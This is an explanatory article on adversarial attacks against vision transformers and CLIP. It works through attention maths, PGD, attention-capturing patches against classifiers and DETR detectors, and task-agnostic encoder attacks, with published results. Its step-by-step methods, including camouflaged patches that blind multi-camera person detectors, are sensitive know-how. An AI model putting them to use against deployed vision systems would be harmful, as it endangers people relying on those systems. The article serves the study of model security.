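# Adversarial attacks on attention in vision transformers and CLIP

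## What are vision transformers, CLIP and adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial attack on an image model is a deliberate change to a picture, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model's output wrong. Some of these attacks target attention, the operation that carries information between parts of the picture inside a vision transformer. Vision transformers are a common type of neural network for images, and good ones are expensive to train, so many developers build on one of a few published networks, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Meta's DINOv2. A change that disrupts the shared network can therefore cause errors in tasks the attacker never considered, such as naming the animal in a photograph or estimating the distance to a wall.

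### From pixels to an attention map

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a network designed for text to pictures with as few changes as possible. The text network takes a sequence of words, so the vision transformer turns a picture into a sequence by cutting it into equal squares. A picture of H × W pixels cut into squares of P × P pixels yields N = HW/P² squares, so a 224 × 224 picture with 16-pixel squares yields 14 × 14 = 196. Each of these squares holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has three colour values. The network multiplies this list of numbers by a learned matrix to produce a patch token, the vector that represents one square of the image.

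The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch token, because nothing else in the sequence records where the square was in the image. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, so 197 tokens enter the first layer in the example. The class token doesn't correspond to any square. It accumulates information about the whole image as it passes through the layers, and its final state serves as a summary of the image.

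A model's name gives its size and the width of its squares in pixels. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with 16-pixel squares. It has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 86 million parameters. The "Large" size has 24 layers and 307 million parameters. ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-pixel picture into 49 squares, so it takes less compute to run but represents the picture more coarsely.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by √d, gives an attention logit, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A large logit means that the query and the key match well. The softmax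 function turns the logits into attention weights by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that every weight is positive and the weights of one query sum to one. The layer then adds up the values of all tokens in proportion to these weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

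For example, in a row with three tokens, the first token's query might give the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's output is the sum of the three values multiplied by these weights. Because the weights must sum to one, one can rise only if others fall. If the third logit rose from 0 to 3, the third token's weight would rise to about 0.67 and the first token's would fall to about 0.24, even though the first logit had not changed.

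Dividing by √d keeps the logits in a moderate range. The dot product of two vectors whose components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish. Gradient-based attacks on attention face the same difficulty.

A layer performs this operation several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called an attention head, has its own learned matrices. ViT-B has 12 heads per layer, each with d = 768/12 = 64. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Each head has its own attention map, the table of attention weights with one row and one column per token. With 12 layers of 12 heads, ViT-B/16 computes 144 maps of 197 × 197 weights for each picture.

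After attention, a small network processes each token separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's output to its input, so attention modifies a token without replacing it. The early layers of older convolutional networks combine only neighbouring pixels, whereas attention lets any part of the image influence every other part within one layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image attention reaches and found that some attention heads in the lowest layers already covered most of it, while others stayed local.

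### One backbone, many tasks

A backbone, or encoder, is a pre-trained network that turns an image into features for many tasks. A head is the small task-specific part that a developer adds on top, and is unrelated to an attention head. Developers often freeze the backbone, which means they leave its published weights unchanged and train only the head.

CLIP connects images with language through an image encoder and a text encoder, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained together in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector that summarises it. Image and text embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so they can be compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and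 0 when they are at right angles. For each batch of N pairs, training compares every image with every text, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false pairs. Each batch contained 32,768 pairs, and the largest vision transformer in the family took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

The trained pair of encoders can classify pictures with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a boxer", passes the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. Retrieval uses the same comparison to rank captions for a given picture, or pictures for a given caption, so both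 tasks depend on the direction of the image embedding. Neither task uses a separately trained head. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier applied to the image features.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions or labels, using one objective for the class token and another for the patch tokens. The patch-token objective matters for tasks that need an answer at every point of the image. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "sky" to each pixel, a single linear layer converts each patch token into a score per class. This gives a coarse map of perhaps 32 × 32 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. For depth estimation, the simplest head attaches the class token to each patch token, and a linear layer sorts the result into 256 ranges of distance.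 Image retrieval ranks images by cosine similarity and needs no head.

These heads are small compared with the backbone. The largest DINOv2 backbone has 1.1 billion parameters and produces tokens of length 1,536, while a linear head for the 150 classes of ADE20K, a common segmentation benchmark, has about 230,000 weights. Such a head can only compute weighted sums of the backbone's outputs, so errors in the patch tokens carry through to its predictions. *DINOv3* (2025) also reports segmentation and depth results with a linear layer on frozen patch outputs. Larger systems also pass a backbone's features to a language model that writes captions or answers questions.

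### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes, one for each pixel value, that an attacker computes to make a model fail. It differs from ordinary image damage in direction rather than size. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. When random noise changes them, the effects on the model's output mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker changes each value in the direction that pushes the model towards an error.

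In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues use "robustness" for resistance to ordinary damage and "security" for resistance to deliberate attack. They measured both on a small DINOv2 backbone with a classification head. Accuracy was 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after strong JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. An attack on the classifier reduced accuracy to zero with a typical change of under three grey levels out of 255.

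The perturbation budget sets the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most eight of these levels. Other experiments limit the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average change over the picture:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared change in grey levels, and PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a fainter perturbation. A change of 8/255 at every pixel gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of about 30 dB, and a change of 2/255 at every pixel gives a PSNR of about 42 dB. A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 grey levels.

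These conversions make it possible to compare results from different laboratories. Pulfer and colleagues run most of their tests at 40 dB. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) allows 2/255 for ordinary classification and image-text retrieval, and 8/255 for zero-shot classification, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. An attack that changed every pixel by the full 8/255 would have a PSNR of about 30 dB, the lower limit for that budget, and about ten times the mean squared change of an attack at 40 dB. Few attacks use the full budget at every pixel, so the PSNR of an 8/255 attack is normally somewhat higher than 30 dB.

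An adversarial patch is instead confined to one small region of the image. The attacker can put anything in that region, as with a printed sticker, but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The region is visible, and it need not match one of the squares that the model converts into patch tokens.

The usual way of finding a perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats four steps:

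1. Run the current image through the network and compute a loss, a single number that the attacker wants to lower. The loss might be the similarity between the features of the current image and those of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, supplies it, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
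3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values in the valid range for an image. This return is the "projection".

Pulfer and colleagues repeat this loop 50 times with a cap of 8/255. Before testing, they round the result to whole grey levels, save it as an image file and load it again, so their scores measure an image that somebody could actually send. Silva and colleagues take 250 steps with the same kind of clipping, but replace the plain gradient step with a variant of the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each value. When the loss compares an image with its own clean version, the two are identical at the start, so their similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is exactly zero. The attack then needs a small random displacement, or rounding error,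 to start changing the image.

### What the attacker must have

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute exact gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another whose weights the attacker can't access, hoping that both models fail in the same way.

Attacks also differ in what they optimise against. A task-specific attack targets the output of one task's head, e.g. the probability of the correct class. It requires the weights of both the head and the backbone, and some record of the correct answer. A task-agnostic attack uses only the backbone, with no labels, text or task heads. It can be untargeted, pushing the features away from their original position in any direction, or targeted, pulling them towards a position the attacker chose. Its loss can be defined on the backbone's output features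 (an embedding loss) or on the attention logits or attention weights inside the backbone (an attention loss).

A white-box, task-agnostic attack has modest requirements. The attacker needs the weights of the backbone, a copy of the picture, enough computing power for some tens or hundreds of gradient steps, and a way to get the altered picture into the system. Pulfer and colleagues also use a set of training images to centre the features before comparing them. OpenAI and Meta have both published their weights, so an attacker can obtain the weights used in a closed product if its developer left the backbone unchanged and the attacker knows or guesses which one it is. Getting the altered picture into the system intact can be harder. According to Pulfer and colleagues, their perturbations lack resilience to transformations such as resizing and flipping, so a service that rescales every upload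 may weaken an attack that does not account for rescaling.

### How experiments measure the damage

Each task has its own measure, and a successful attack pushes some of them up and others down.

| Measure | Task | What it records | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Mostly classification and retrieval | Share of attacked inputs for which the output is wrong | Higher |
| Accuracy | Classification, question answering | Share of correct answers | Lower |
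| Recall at K (R@K) | Retrieval between images and text | Share of queries with a correct match among the top K results | Lower |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | Image retrieval, object detection | How consistently correct results rank above wrong ones | Lower |
| Mean intersection over union (mIoU) | Segmentation | Area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area that the two cover together, averaged over classes | Lower |
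| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Depth estimation | Typical size of the error in predicted distance | Higher |
| CIDEr | Captioning | Overlap in phrasing with captions by people, with more credit for distinctive phrases | Lower |

In image retrieval, average precision is calculated by finding the share of correct pictures up to each position in the ranking where a correct picture appears, then averaging these shares. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all queries. In object detection, the ranking consists of detected boxes ordered by confidence, and the scores are averaged over object classes.

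Silva and colleagues head their retrieval columns R@1, R@5 and R@10, the usual labels for recall, but report attack success at that rank. When pictures are used to search for captions, this is the percentage of attacked pictures with no correct caption in the top K results. When captions are used to search for pictures, it is the percentage of captions whose picture is not in the top K. These figures rise as the attack gets stronger, whereas recall would fall. Success at R@10 is also harder to achieve than success at R@1, because the attack has to push every correct match out of the top ten.

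Scores are also reported on different scales. CIDEr for clean images is 1.29 in the captioning experiment by Silva and colleagues and 131.4 in the one by Pulfer and colleagues. The captioning models differ, but most of the gap is because the second score is multiplied by 100. mIoU scales differ in the same way, with 0.42 reported in one place and 81.4 in another, though the datasets also differ.

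Pulfer and colleagues define a relative efficiency to compare an attack across tasks whose performance is measured in different units. They divide the loss of performance under the task-agnostic attack by the loss under an attack made for that task, and multiply by 100. A value of 0% means that the task-agnostic attack did not reduce performance, and 100% means that it reduced performance as much as the task-specific attack did. The value can exceed 100% because the optimisation that produces the task-specific attack may not find the strongest one.

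## How can a change in pixels take control of attention?

Researchers first tested vision transformers with the attacks they already used on convolutional networks, such as PGD against a classifier's output. Many found that the transformers resisted better. A common explanation was that transformers depend less than convolutional networks on fine, high-frequency detail, which a faint perturbation easily alters. Others ran the same kinds of attack and found the two architectures equally vulnerable, as *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes.

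Differences in training explain some of the disagreement. According to *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes with different training recipes, and convolutional networks were as robust to attack as transformers when trained with the transformers' recipe. *RobustART* (2021) also aligned the training settings but found transformers more robust to adversarial noise and less robust to natural noise.

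In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran four standard attacks and found transformers more robust under all of them. They also compared the attention maps of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 0.003, or about 0.8 grey levels. The maps hardly changed, even in the deeper layers. This could mean either that attention is hard to disturb or that the attack did not target it. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argued that standard attacks barely target attention, and they traced this to the gradient.

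### Two routes through an attention layer

One attention head turns its input tokens X into the output A X W_V, where A is the table of attention weights and W_V is the learned matrix that produces the values. The weights also depend on X, so a small change dX in the tokens affects the output O in two ways. The product rule separates them:

dO = (dA) X W_V + A (dX) W_V

The dA term is the effect of redirecting attention, which mixes the same values in new proportions, and the dX term is the effect of changing the values while the proportions stay fixed. To compare the two, Lovisotto and colleagues divided the gradient through the attention weights by the gradient through the values, element by element, and took the median over tokens and attention heads. In the early and middle layers of ViT and DeiT models, this ratio was mostly between 0.03 and 0.06, so the gradient through the attention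 weights was typically about 20 times smaller.

PGD adds the two contributions together before it takes a step, so the values almost entirely determine the direction of that step. An attack on the classifier's output therefore proceeds nearly as if the attention weights were constants. The imbalance shrinks towards the end of the network. Averaged over 100 images, the ratio reached 0.25 in the last layer of ViT-B and 0.47 in the last layer of the smaller ViT-S, but by then the tokens have already passed through ten or eleven layers of attention.

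A change in pixels can take control of attention largely because of the softmax. If a is an attention weight, its derivative with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a). At a = 0.67, the largest weight in the three-token example above, the derivative is about 0.22, so raising the logit by 0.1 raises the weight by about 0.02. At a = 0.9999, where the softmax has saturated, the derivative is about 0.0001, and the same change in the logit has almost no effect.

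The formula also gives about 0.0001 at a = 0.0001, which matters more to an attacker who wants to promote a token that receives little attention. Suppose the token's logit is 10 below that of one dominant token, so its weight is about 0.00005. Raising the logit by 1 increases the weight to only 0.00012, whereas raising it by 10 increases the weight to one half. The weight barely changes over most of that increase in the logit. The derivative can also be small without saturation if the sequence is long. If 197 tokens share attention equally, each weight is about 0.005, and so is its derivative.

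### How sensitive attention can become

The dA term isn't always small. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This means there is no constant K such that the output always changes by at most K times as much as the input.

The reason is visible in the simplest case, where each of N tokens is a single number and the logit between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is c·xᵢ·xⱼ. If xᵢ is 0, all its logits are 0, it gives every token the weight 1/N, and its output is the mean of all the tokens. The derivative of that output with respect to xᵢ is

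c · Var(x) + 1/N

The 1/N term comes from the values, and the variance term comes from the attention weights. With c = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7, so moving the first token by 0.01 moves its output by about 0.67. Replacing 10 and −10 with 100 and −100 would make the effect about a hundred times larger. The sensitivity is unbounded because the theorem allows the tokens to be arbitrarily far apart.

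In the general formula, each token contributes to the variance in proportion to its attention weight. This weighting reconciles the theorem with the measurements by Lovisotto and colleagues. Attention hardly responds to a small change when nearly all the weight is on one token, because the weighted variance is then close to zero. It can respond strongly when the weights are even and the tokens differ widely.

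The theorem does not guarantee that an attack will work, because real inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, and attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the bound on this constant grows with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. A large bound allows attention to change a lot when the pixels change by 8/255, but only an experiment can show that it does. Kim and colleagues also designed an alternative that is Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. It computes the logits from the squared distance between query and key, and uses the same learned matrix for both.

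### One key moves towards every query

Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention layer with random tokens to find out when an attacker can capture attention. Each component of a token had mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied a token by −w and the key matrix multiplied it by w, so a token's query and key pointed in opposite directions. The attacker could change each component of one token by at most ε. The attack succeeded if that token's attention weight was at least 0.99 for at least 95% of the queries.

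Three properties reduced the ε that the attacker needed: larger projection weights w, more dimensions d, and inputs whose mean was further from zero. A short calculation shows why. If the attacker lowers every component of the altered token by ε, the logit between its key and a query rises on average by

ε w² μ √d

with a standard deviation of εw² from one query to the next. For w = 1, μ = 1, d = 64 and ε = 1, the rise is 8, give or take about 1. Since the softmax takes exponentials, that multiplies the token's share relative to the others by roughly 3,000, and it does so for practically every query at once. If μ were 0, the average rise would be 0. The logit would go up for half the queries and down for the other half.

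Uncentred inputs separate the queries and keys into two clusters. The centres of the clusters are 2wμ apart in each dimension, while the spread within each cluster is w, so a larger mean moves the clusters further apart without making them wider. All queries then lie in about the same direction from a distant key, and a key that moves in that direction becomes a better match for all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

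Trained models have these properties to a considerable degree. Most attention heads have many dimensions. The normalisation step before attention usually includes a learned offset, which leaves the inputs uncentred, and separate offsets for queries and keys have a similar effect. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the projection weights by computing the largest factor by which the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this factor was 0.8 before training, 61 in trained ViT-B and 175 in trained DeiT-B. By the sixth layer, it was about 5 in ViT-B and 29 in DeiT-B. Extending the results from the artificial layer to real networks is still an inference, so they tested it by attacking real networks.

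### Attention losses before and after the softmax

Their attack, Attention-Fool, optimises an adversarial patch with a loss on the attention logits. Let i* be the token at the patch's location and B_ji* the logit between query j and that token's key. For one attention head h in layer l with n queries, the loss is the average logit

L_hl = (1/n) Σ_j B_ji*

which the attacker maximises. This loss doesn't pass through the softmax of the layer it targets, so it keeps a useful gradient when the token's weight is close to zero. Another version includes only the query of the class token, because a classifier makes its decision from that token.

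A network has many attention heads, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which are easiest to capture. Attention-Fool therefore combines their losses with a smooth maximum, log Σ e^L, first over the heads in each layer and then over the layers. For losses of 3, 1 and 1, the smooth maximum is 3.24, and the largest loss gets 79% of the weight in its gradient. A plain average would weight all three equally, even if one head was nearly captured, while a hard maximum would use only the largest. On ViT-B, the smooth maximum and the plain average both brought accuracy close to zero, but the hard maximum left it at 45.5%.

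Scaling the queries and keys matters even more. Lovisotto and colleagues divide each attention head's queries and keys by their average length before computing the loss, so that heads with naturally large logits don't dominate it. Without this step, the attack left ViT-B with about 80% accuracy, much higher than when the attack used no attention loss.

Fu and colleagues developed a related attack, Patch-Fool, at about the same time. It finds the square of the clean image that receives the most attention in the model's fifth layer, then lets the attacker overwrite that square. Its attention loss is the sum of the post-softmax attention weights from all queries to that square's token. The attack combines this loss with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls.

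In the paper's own test, the attention loss contributed little. With one altered square, cross-entropy alone reduced the accuracy of DeiT-B to 22.1%. Adding the attention loss made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%. Removing the part of the attention gradient that pointed against the classification gradient brought accuracy down to 19.0%, and only then did the attention loss improve on cross-entropy alone. Cross-entropy alone still reduced accuracy to 24.8% when the square was chosen at random instead of by attention. Most of the damage therefore came from being able to rewrite one square completely.

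### Classification with one altered square

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures by placing a 16 × 16 adversarial patch in the top left corner, where it filled exactly one of the model's squares. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 picture. They ran PGD for 250 steps, both with and without momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps so that erratic movements cancel. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and every attack in it used momentum. Models whose names end in 384 take 384 × 384 pictures.

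| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | With attention loss, all queries | With attention loss, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 49.0 | n/a | n/a |

On ViT-B, cross-entropy alone left accuracy at 13.5% without momentum and much lower with it. Adding the attention loss then removed nearly all the remaining accuracy, but this was a smaller drop than momentum had produced. The attention loss strengthened the attack more clearly on ViT-B-384, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the picture. On DeiT-B, the version of the loss for all queries made the attack slightly weaker, and on DeiT-B-384 neither version changed much. When the patch was in the centre of the picture,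 both versions weakened the attack on DeiT-B-384 by several points.

The advantage also shrank in targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. With the class-token loss, the success rate rose from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B but fell from 23.8% to 22.4% on ViT-B-384. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses.

They also ran Patch-Fool's attention loss with their own optimiser and patch location. It left ViT-B at 17.5% and DeiT-B at 52.9%, which is worse than cross-entropy with momentum and no attention loss. This fits their argument about the softmax and the poor result Fu and colleagues got when they simply added the two losses.

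The table is weaker evidence against transformers in the early dispute than it seems, because the location of the patch favoured ResNet-50. ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy and every transformer kept less, but with the patch in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 31.1%, below the 42.3% of DeiT-B-384 under cross-entropy.

Fu and colleagues found that whether DeiT-S or ResNet-50 is more robust also depends on how the attacker distributes the change. When they altered 0.5% of an image's pixels, all within one square, DeiT-S kept 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When the same number of pixels could be anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 only 0.2%. The ranking also changed with the strength of the attack. Within one square, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2% at a budget of 8/255, but at 128/255 DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. The early experiments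 had mostly used faint changes across the whole image, and transformers do comparatively well under those conditions.

### Object detection with a remote patch

It is hard to tell from classification whether captured attention causes the error, because most of these attacks also optimise the classification loss. A test on DETR, the first detection transformer, gives clearer evidence. DETR passes the picture through a convolutional backbone, then a transformer encoder in which the resulting feature tokens exchange information, and finally a decoder that locates the objects. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near the top left corner and optimised it so that DETR would miss objects elsewhere. They applied the attention loss only in the first encoder layer, because they expected the backbone's large outputs to make that layer fragile.

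The test used 100 pictures from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and left out boxes that mostly overlapped the patch. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 100 for a 64 × 64 patch, which covers less than 0.64% of the picture. R50 and R101 are backbones with 50 and 101 layers, and the DC5 versions produce a feature grid with twice the resolution.

| Backbone | Clean | Cross-entropy only | Both losses | Attention loss only | Both losses, attacked key restored |
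|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 | 52.9 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 56.6 |

The attention-only attack did more damage than cross-entropy for all four backbones at this patch size, even though it includes no loss on DETR's output. With smaller patches the result was mixed. At 56 × 56, the attention-only attack was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on R50, leaving 38.1 mAP against 37.7. At 48 × 48, it was level on R50 and clearly weaker on DC5-R50 (32.6 against 27.7). Combining both losses did more damage than cross-entropy alone in every case.

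For the last column, Lovisotto and colleagues kept the patch but replaced the one key it was meant to promote with the same key from the clean picture. This restored most or nearly all of the lost performance. The same swap hardly helped against patches made with cross-entropy alone, where mAP stayed at 17.5 on DC5-R50 and 33.4 on R101. The effect of the attention-loss patches therefore depended on a single token among hundreds or thousands, while the cross-entropy patches worked in some other way.

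A more recent experiment isolates the choice between logits and weights. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR by faintly perturbing the whole image instead of adding a patch. They used a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps, and optimised only the attention of tokens inside detected objects. They tried four disturbed attention patterns as targets, including dispersion, in which every token receives equal attention.

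On the 5,000 COCO validation pictures, clean mAP was 42.1. Dispersion reduced it to 0.97 with a loss on the logits and to 7.96 with a loss on the weights. Re-ranking, which reverses the order of the logits, reduced it to 1.28 and 7.45 respectively. The softmax therefore weakened the attacks, but even those with a loss on the weights removed more than 80% of mAP.

The size of the gradient alone can't explain the gap, because these PGD steps use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Shrinking every token's contribution equally would leave the steps unchanged, but the softmax shrinks them unequally, so tokens with almost no weight barely affect the direction of the step. Ten steps also leave little time to recover from a poor start, so a longer attack might narrow the gap.

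### When queries share no key

Capturing one key works only if every query compares itself with that key. Deformable attention, which many newer detection transformers use to save computation, drops this comparison. Each query reads from a few points, for example four, and the layer computes both the positions of these points and their weights directly from the query. Its output has the form

Σ_k A_k x(p + Δp_k)

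where p is the query's reference position, Δp_k is the offset to the k-th point and x(·) is the feature at that point. The content of a token has no influence on how much weight other queries give it in that layer. An attacker can move one key as far as they like, and the queries will go on reading from the same places.

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that an attack built for dot-product attention did little to Deformable DETR, even with larger patches. Their own attack targets the positions of the points that queries read. Its pointer loss is the squared distance between those points and a location the attacker chooses. A second loss raises the points' scores before the softmax.

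In the collaborative version, the attacker uses two patches. A source patch redirects the reading positions towards a target patch elsewhere in the picture, and the target patch contains a pattern that raises the detector's error. A standalone version combines both functions in one patch, and Attention-Fool performs both with one token.

Both versions reduced average precision on COCO to 0% with patches that covered less than 0.4% of a 768 × 768 picture, so two patches were not essential. Using only the pointer and score losses, without labels or a detection loss, also caused serious damage but needed larger patches or more of them. Alam and colleagues optimised on 360 pictures and evaluated on 40, so the 0% figure comes from a small sample.

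Splitthe attack between source and target patches has a clearer use in a system with several cameras. Alam and colleagues attacked a detector that combines seven overlapping views of a public space and lets tokens from one view attend to tokens from all the others. The attack still worked when the source and target patches were in different views. Patches covering 0.1% of the combined views reduced the detector's accuracy to 0%. The researchers suggest disguising the source as a printed T-shirt and the target as a stationary bag or tent, but they tested the attack by altering recorded images.

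### Patches that could be printed

Later work also describes attacks as capturing attention. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence against patches, describes an attack on a vision transformer as steering the class token by raising one column of the attention map, the weights that all queries give to the patch's token. Jayasundara and colleagues describe LQA, a 2026 attack on detection transformers that places the patch on an object and draws attention to it in both the encoder and the decoder.

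A pattern on cloth bends, turns and changes with the light, unlike an optimised square of coloured noise in a digital file. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulated these conditions while optimising patches that make a classifier fail to recognise a person. At each step they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, resized it, sheared it, varied its brightness and added a crease like a fold in clothing. Two further losses kept the patch smooth and similar to an ordinary image.

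The attack was tested on four ViT-B/16 backbones after their last four layers and a new head had been trained to separate people from other objects. The success rate is the share of pictures of people that the model no longer recognised as people.

| Backbone | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DINO (self-supervised, a predecessor of DINOv2) | 99.97% |
| ViT, supervised on ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
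| ViT, supervised on the larger ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |

These patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, compared with 0.5% for Attention-Fool on ViT-B. The pictures were close crops of single objects, so a patch of that size can cover much of the person. The loss used to optimise the patches contains no attention term, and the high success rates don't depend on capturing attention in the sense of Lovisotto and colleagues. Cools and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each model, so they carried over the method from convolutional networks, but not the finished patches. They attribute the better result of the ImageNet-21k model to its larger and more varied training data. This is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models, and DINOv3, which had far more training data than either, did only about one percentage point better than the ImageNet-1k model.

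## How can an attack on the encoder alone disrupt classification, retrieval and segmentation?

Most of the attacks described so far were optimised against a classifier or an object detector. Silva and colleagues use only the backbone, without labels, captions or a task head. They change the whole picture faintly until the backbone's attention and features no longer resemble those of the original. The altered pictures reduce models' performance in classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation.

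An attack on the encoder alone can work because a head applies the same fixed calculation to whatever features it receives. Suppose that CLIP's embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred. A photograph's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the embeddings of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the answer is "dog". If a perturbation changes the image embedding to (0.6, 0.8), the similarities swap and the answer becomes "cat", although the attacker never saw either prompt. The new embedding still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old one, so a small change in direction is enough when two answers are close.

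An attack without labels can also move the embedding in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. If the embedding had turned to (1, 0), it would have moved further from its original position, to a cosine similarity of 0.8, but it would match "dog" better than before. Silva and colleagues argue that moving an image embedding away from its clean position also moves it away from the matching text, because CLIP's training aligned the two. This is only a tendency. But with 1,000 classes or thousands of captions to choose from, a large displacement will usually leave the embedding closer to some wrong answer than to the right one.

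A linear segmentation head fails for a similar reason. If W is its weight matrix and a patch token changes from t to t + d, the patch's class scores change by Wd, and the prediction changes if Wd alters which class has the highest score. With 150 classes and tokens of length 1,536, W maps at least 1,386 of the 1,536 independent directions to zero, so changes along them have no effect. An attacker who doesn't know W can't avoid putting part of the change into those directions, whereas a task-specific attack can.

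### The attack step by step

The attack is a variant of the PGD loop:

1. Pass the clean picture through the backbone once, and store the last layer's attention map for every attention head, along with the embedding.
2. Add the current perturbation to the picture, pass the result through the backbone, and compute its attention map and embedding.
3. Compute an attention loss, which measures how much the clean and attacked attention weights overlap, and an embedding loss, which compares the two embeddings.
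4. Rescale the embedding loss so that both terms have the same size, and add them.
5. Update the pixels and clip the perturbation to the budget as in ordinary PGD, then go back to step 2, for 250 iterations in all.

In preliminary experiments, Silva and colleagues found that attacking earlier layers gave slightly worse results than attacking the last one, but they don't report the figures.

The Adam optimiser starts with a learning rate of 0.01, and its first step moves nearly every value by about that much, regardless of the gradient's size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a budget of 2/255 is 0.0078, so the first step takes most values to the edge of the budget. The remaining iterations mainly determine which values go up and which go down. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031, leaves room for about three steps of that size.

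Unlike Pulfer and colleagues, Silva and colleagues don't mention rounding the finished image to whole grey levels. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, rounding would leave only five possible changes to each pixel value, from −2 to +2. Saving the image in an ordinary file format, which requires this rounding, might somewhat weaken an attack that depends on finer changes.

### The attention loss on one row

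Let A be the clean attention weights and A′ the attacked ones. The attention loss is

L_atn = Σ_h 1/(N − 1)² Σ_r Σ_c A_hrc · A′_hrc

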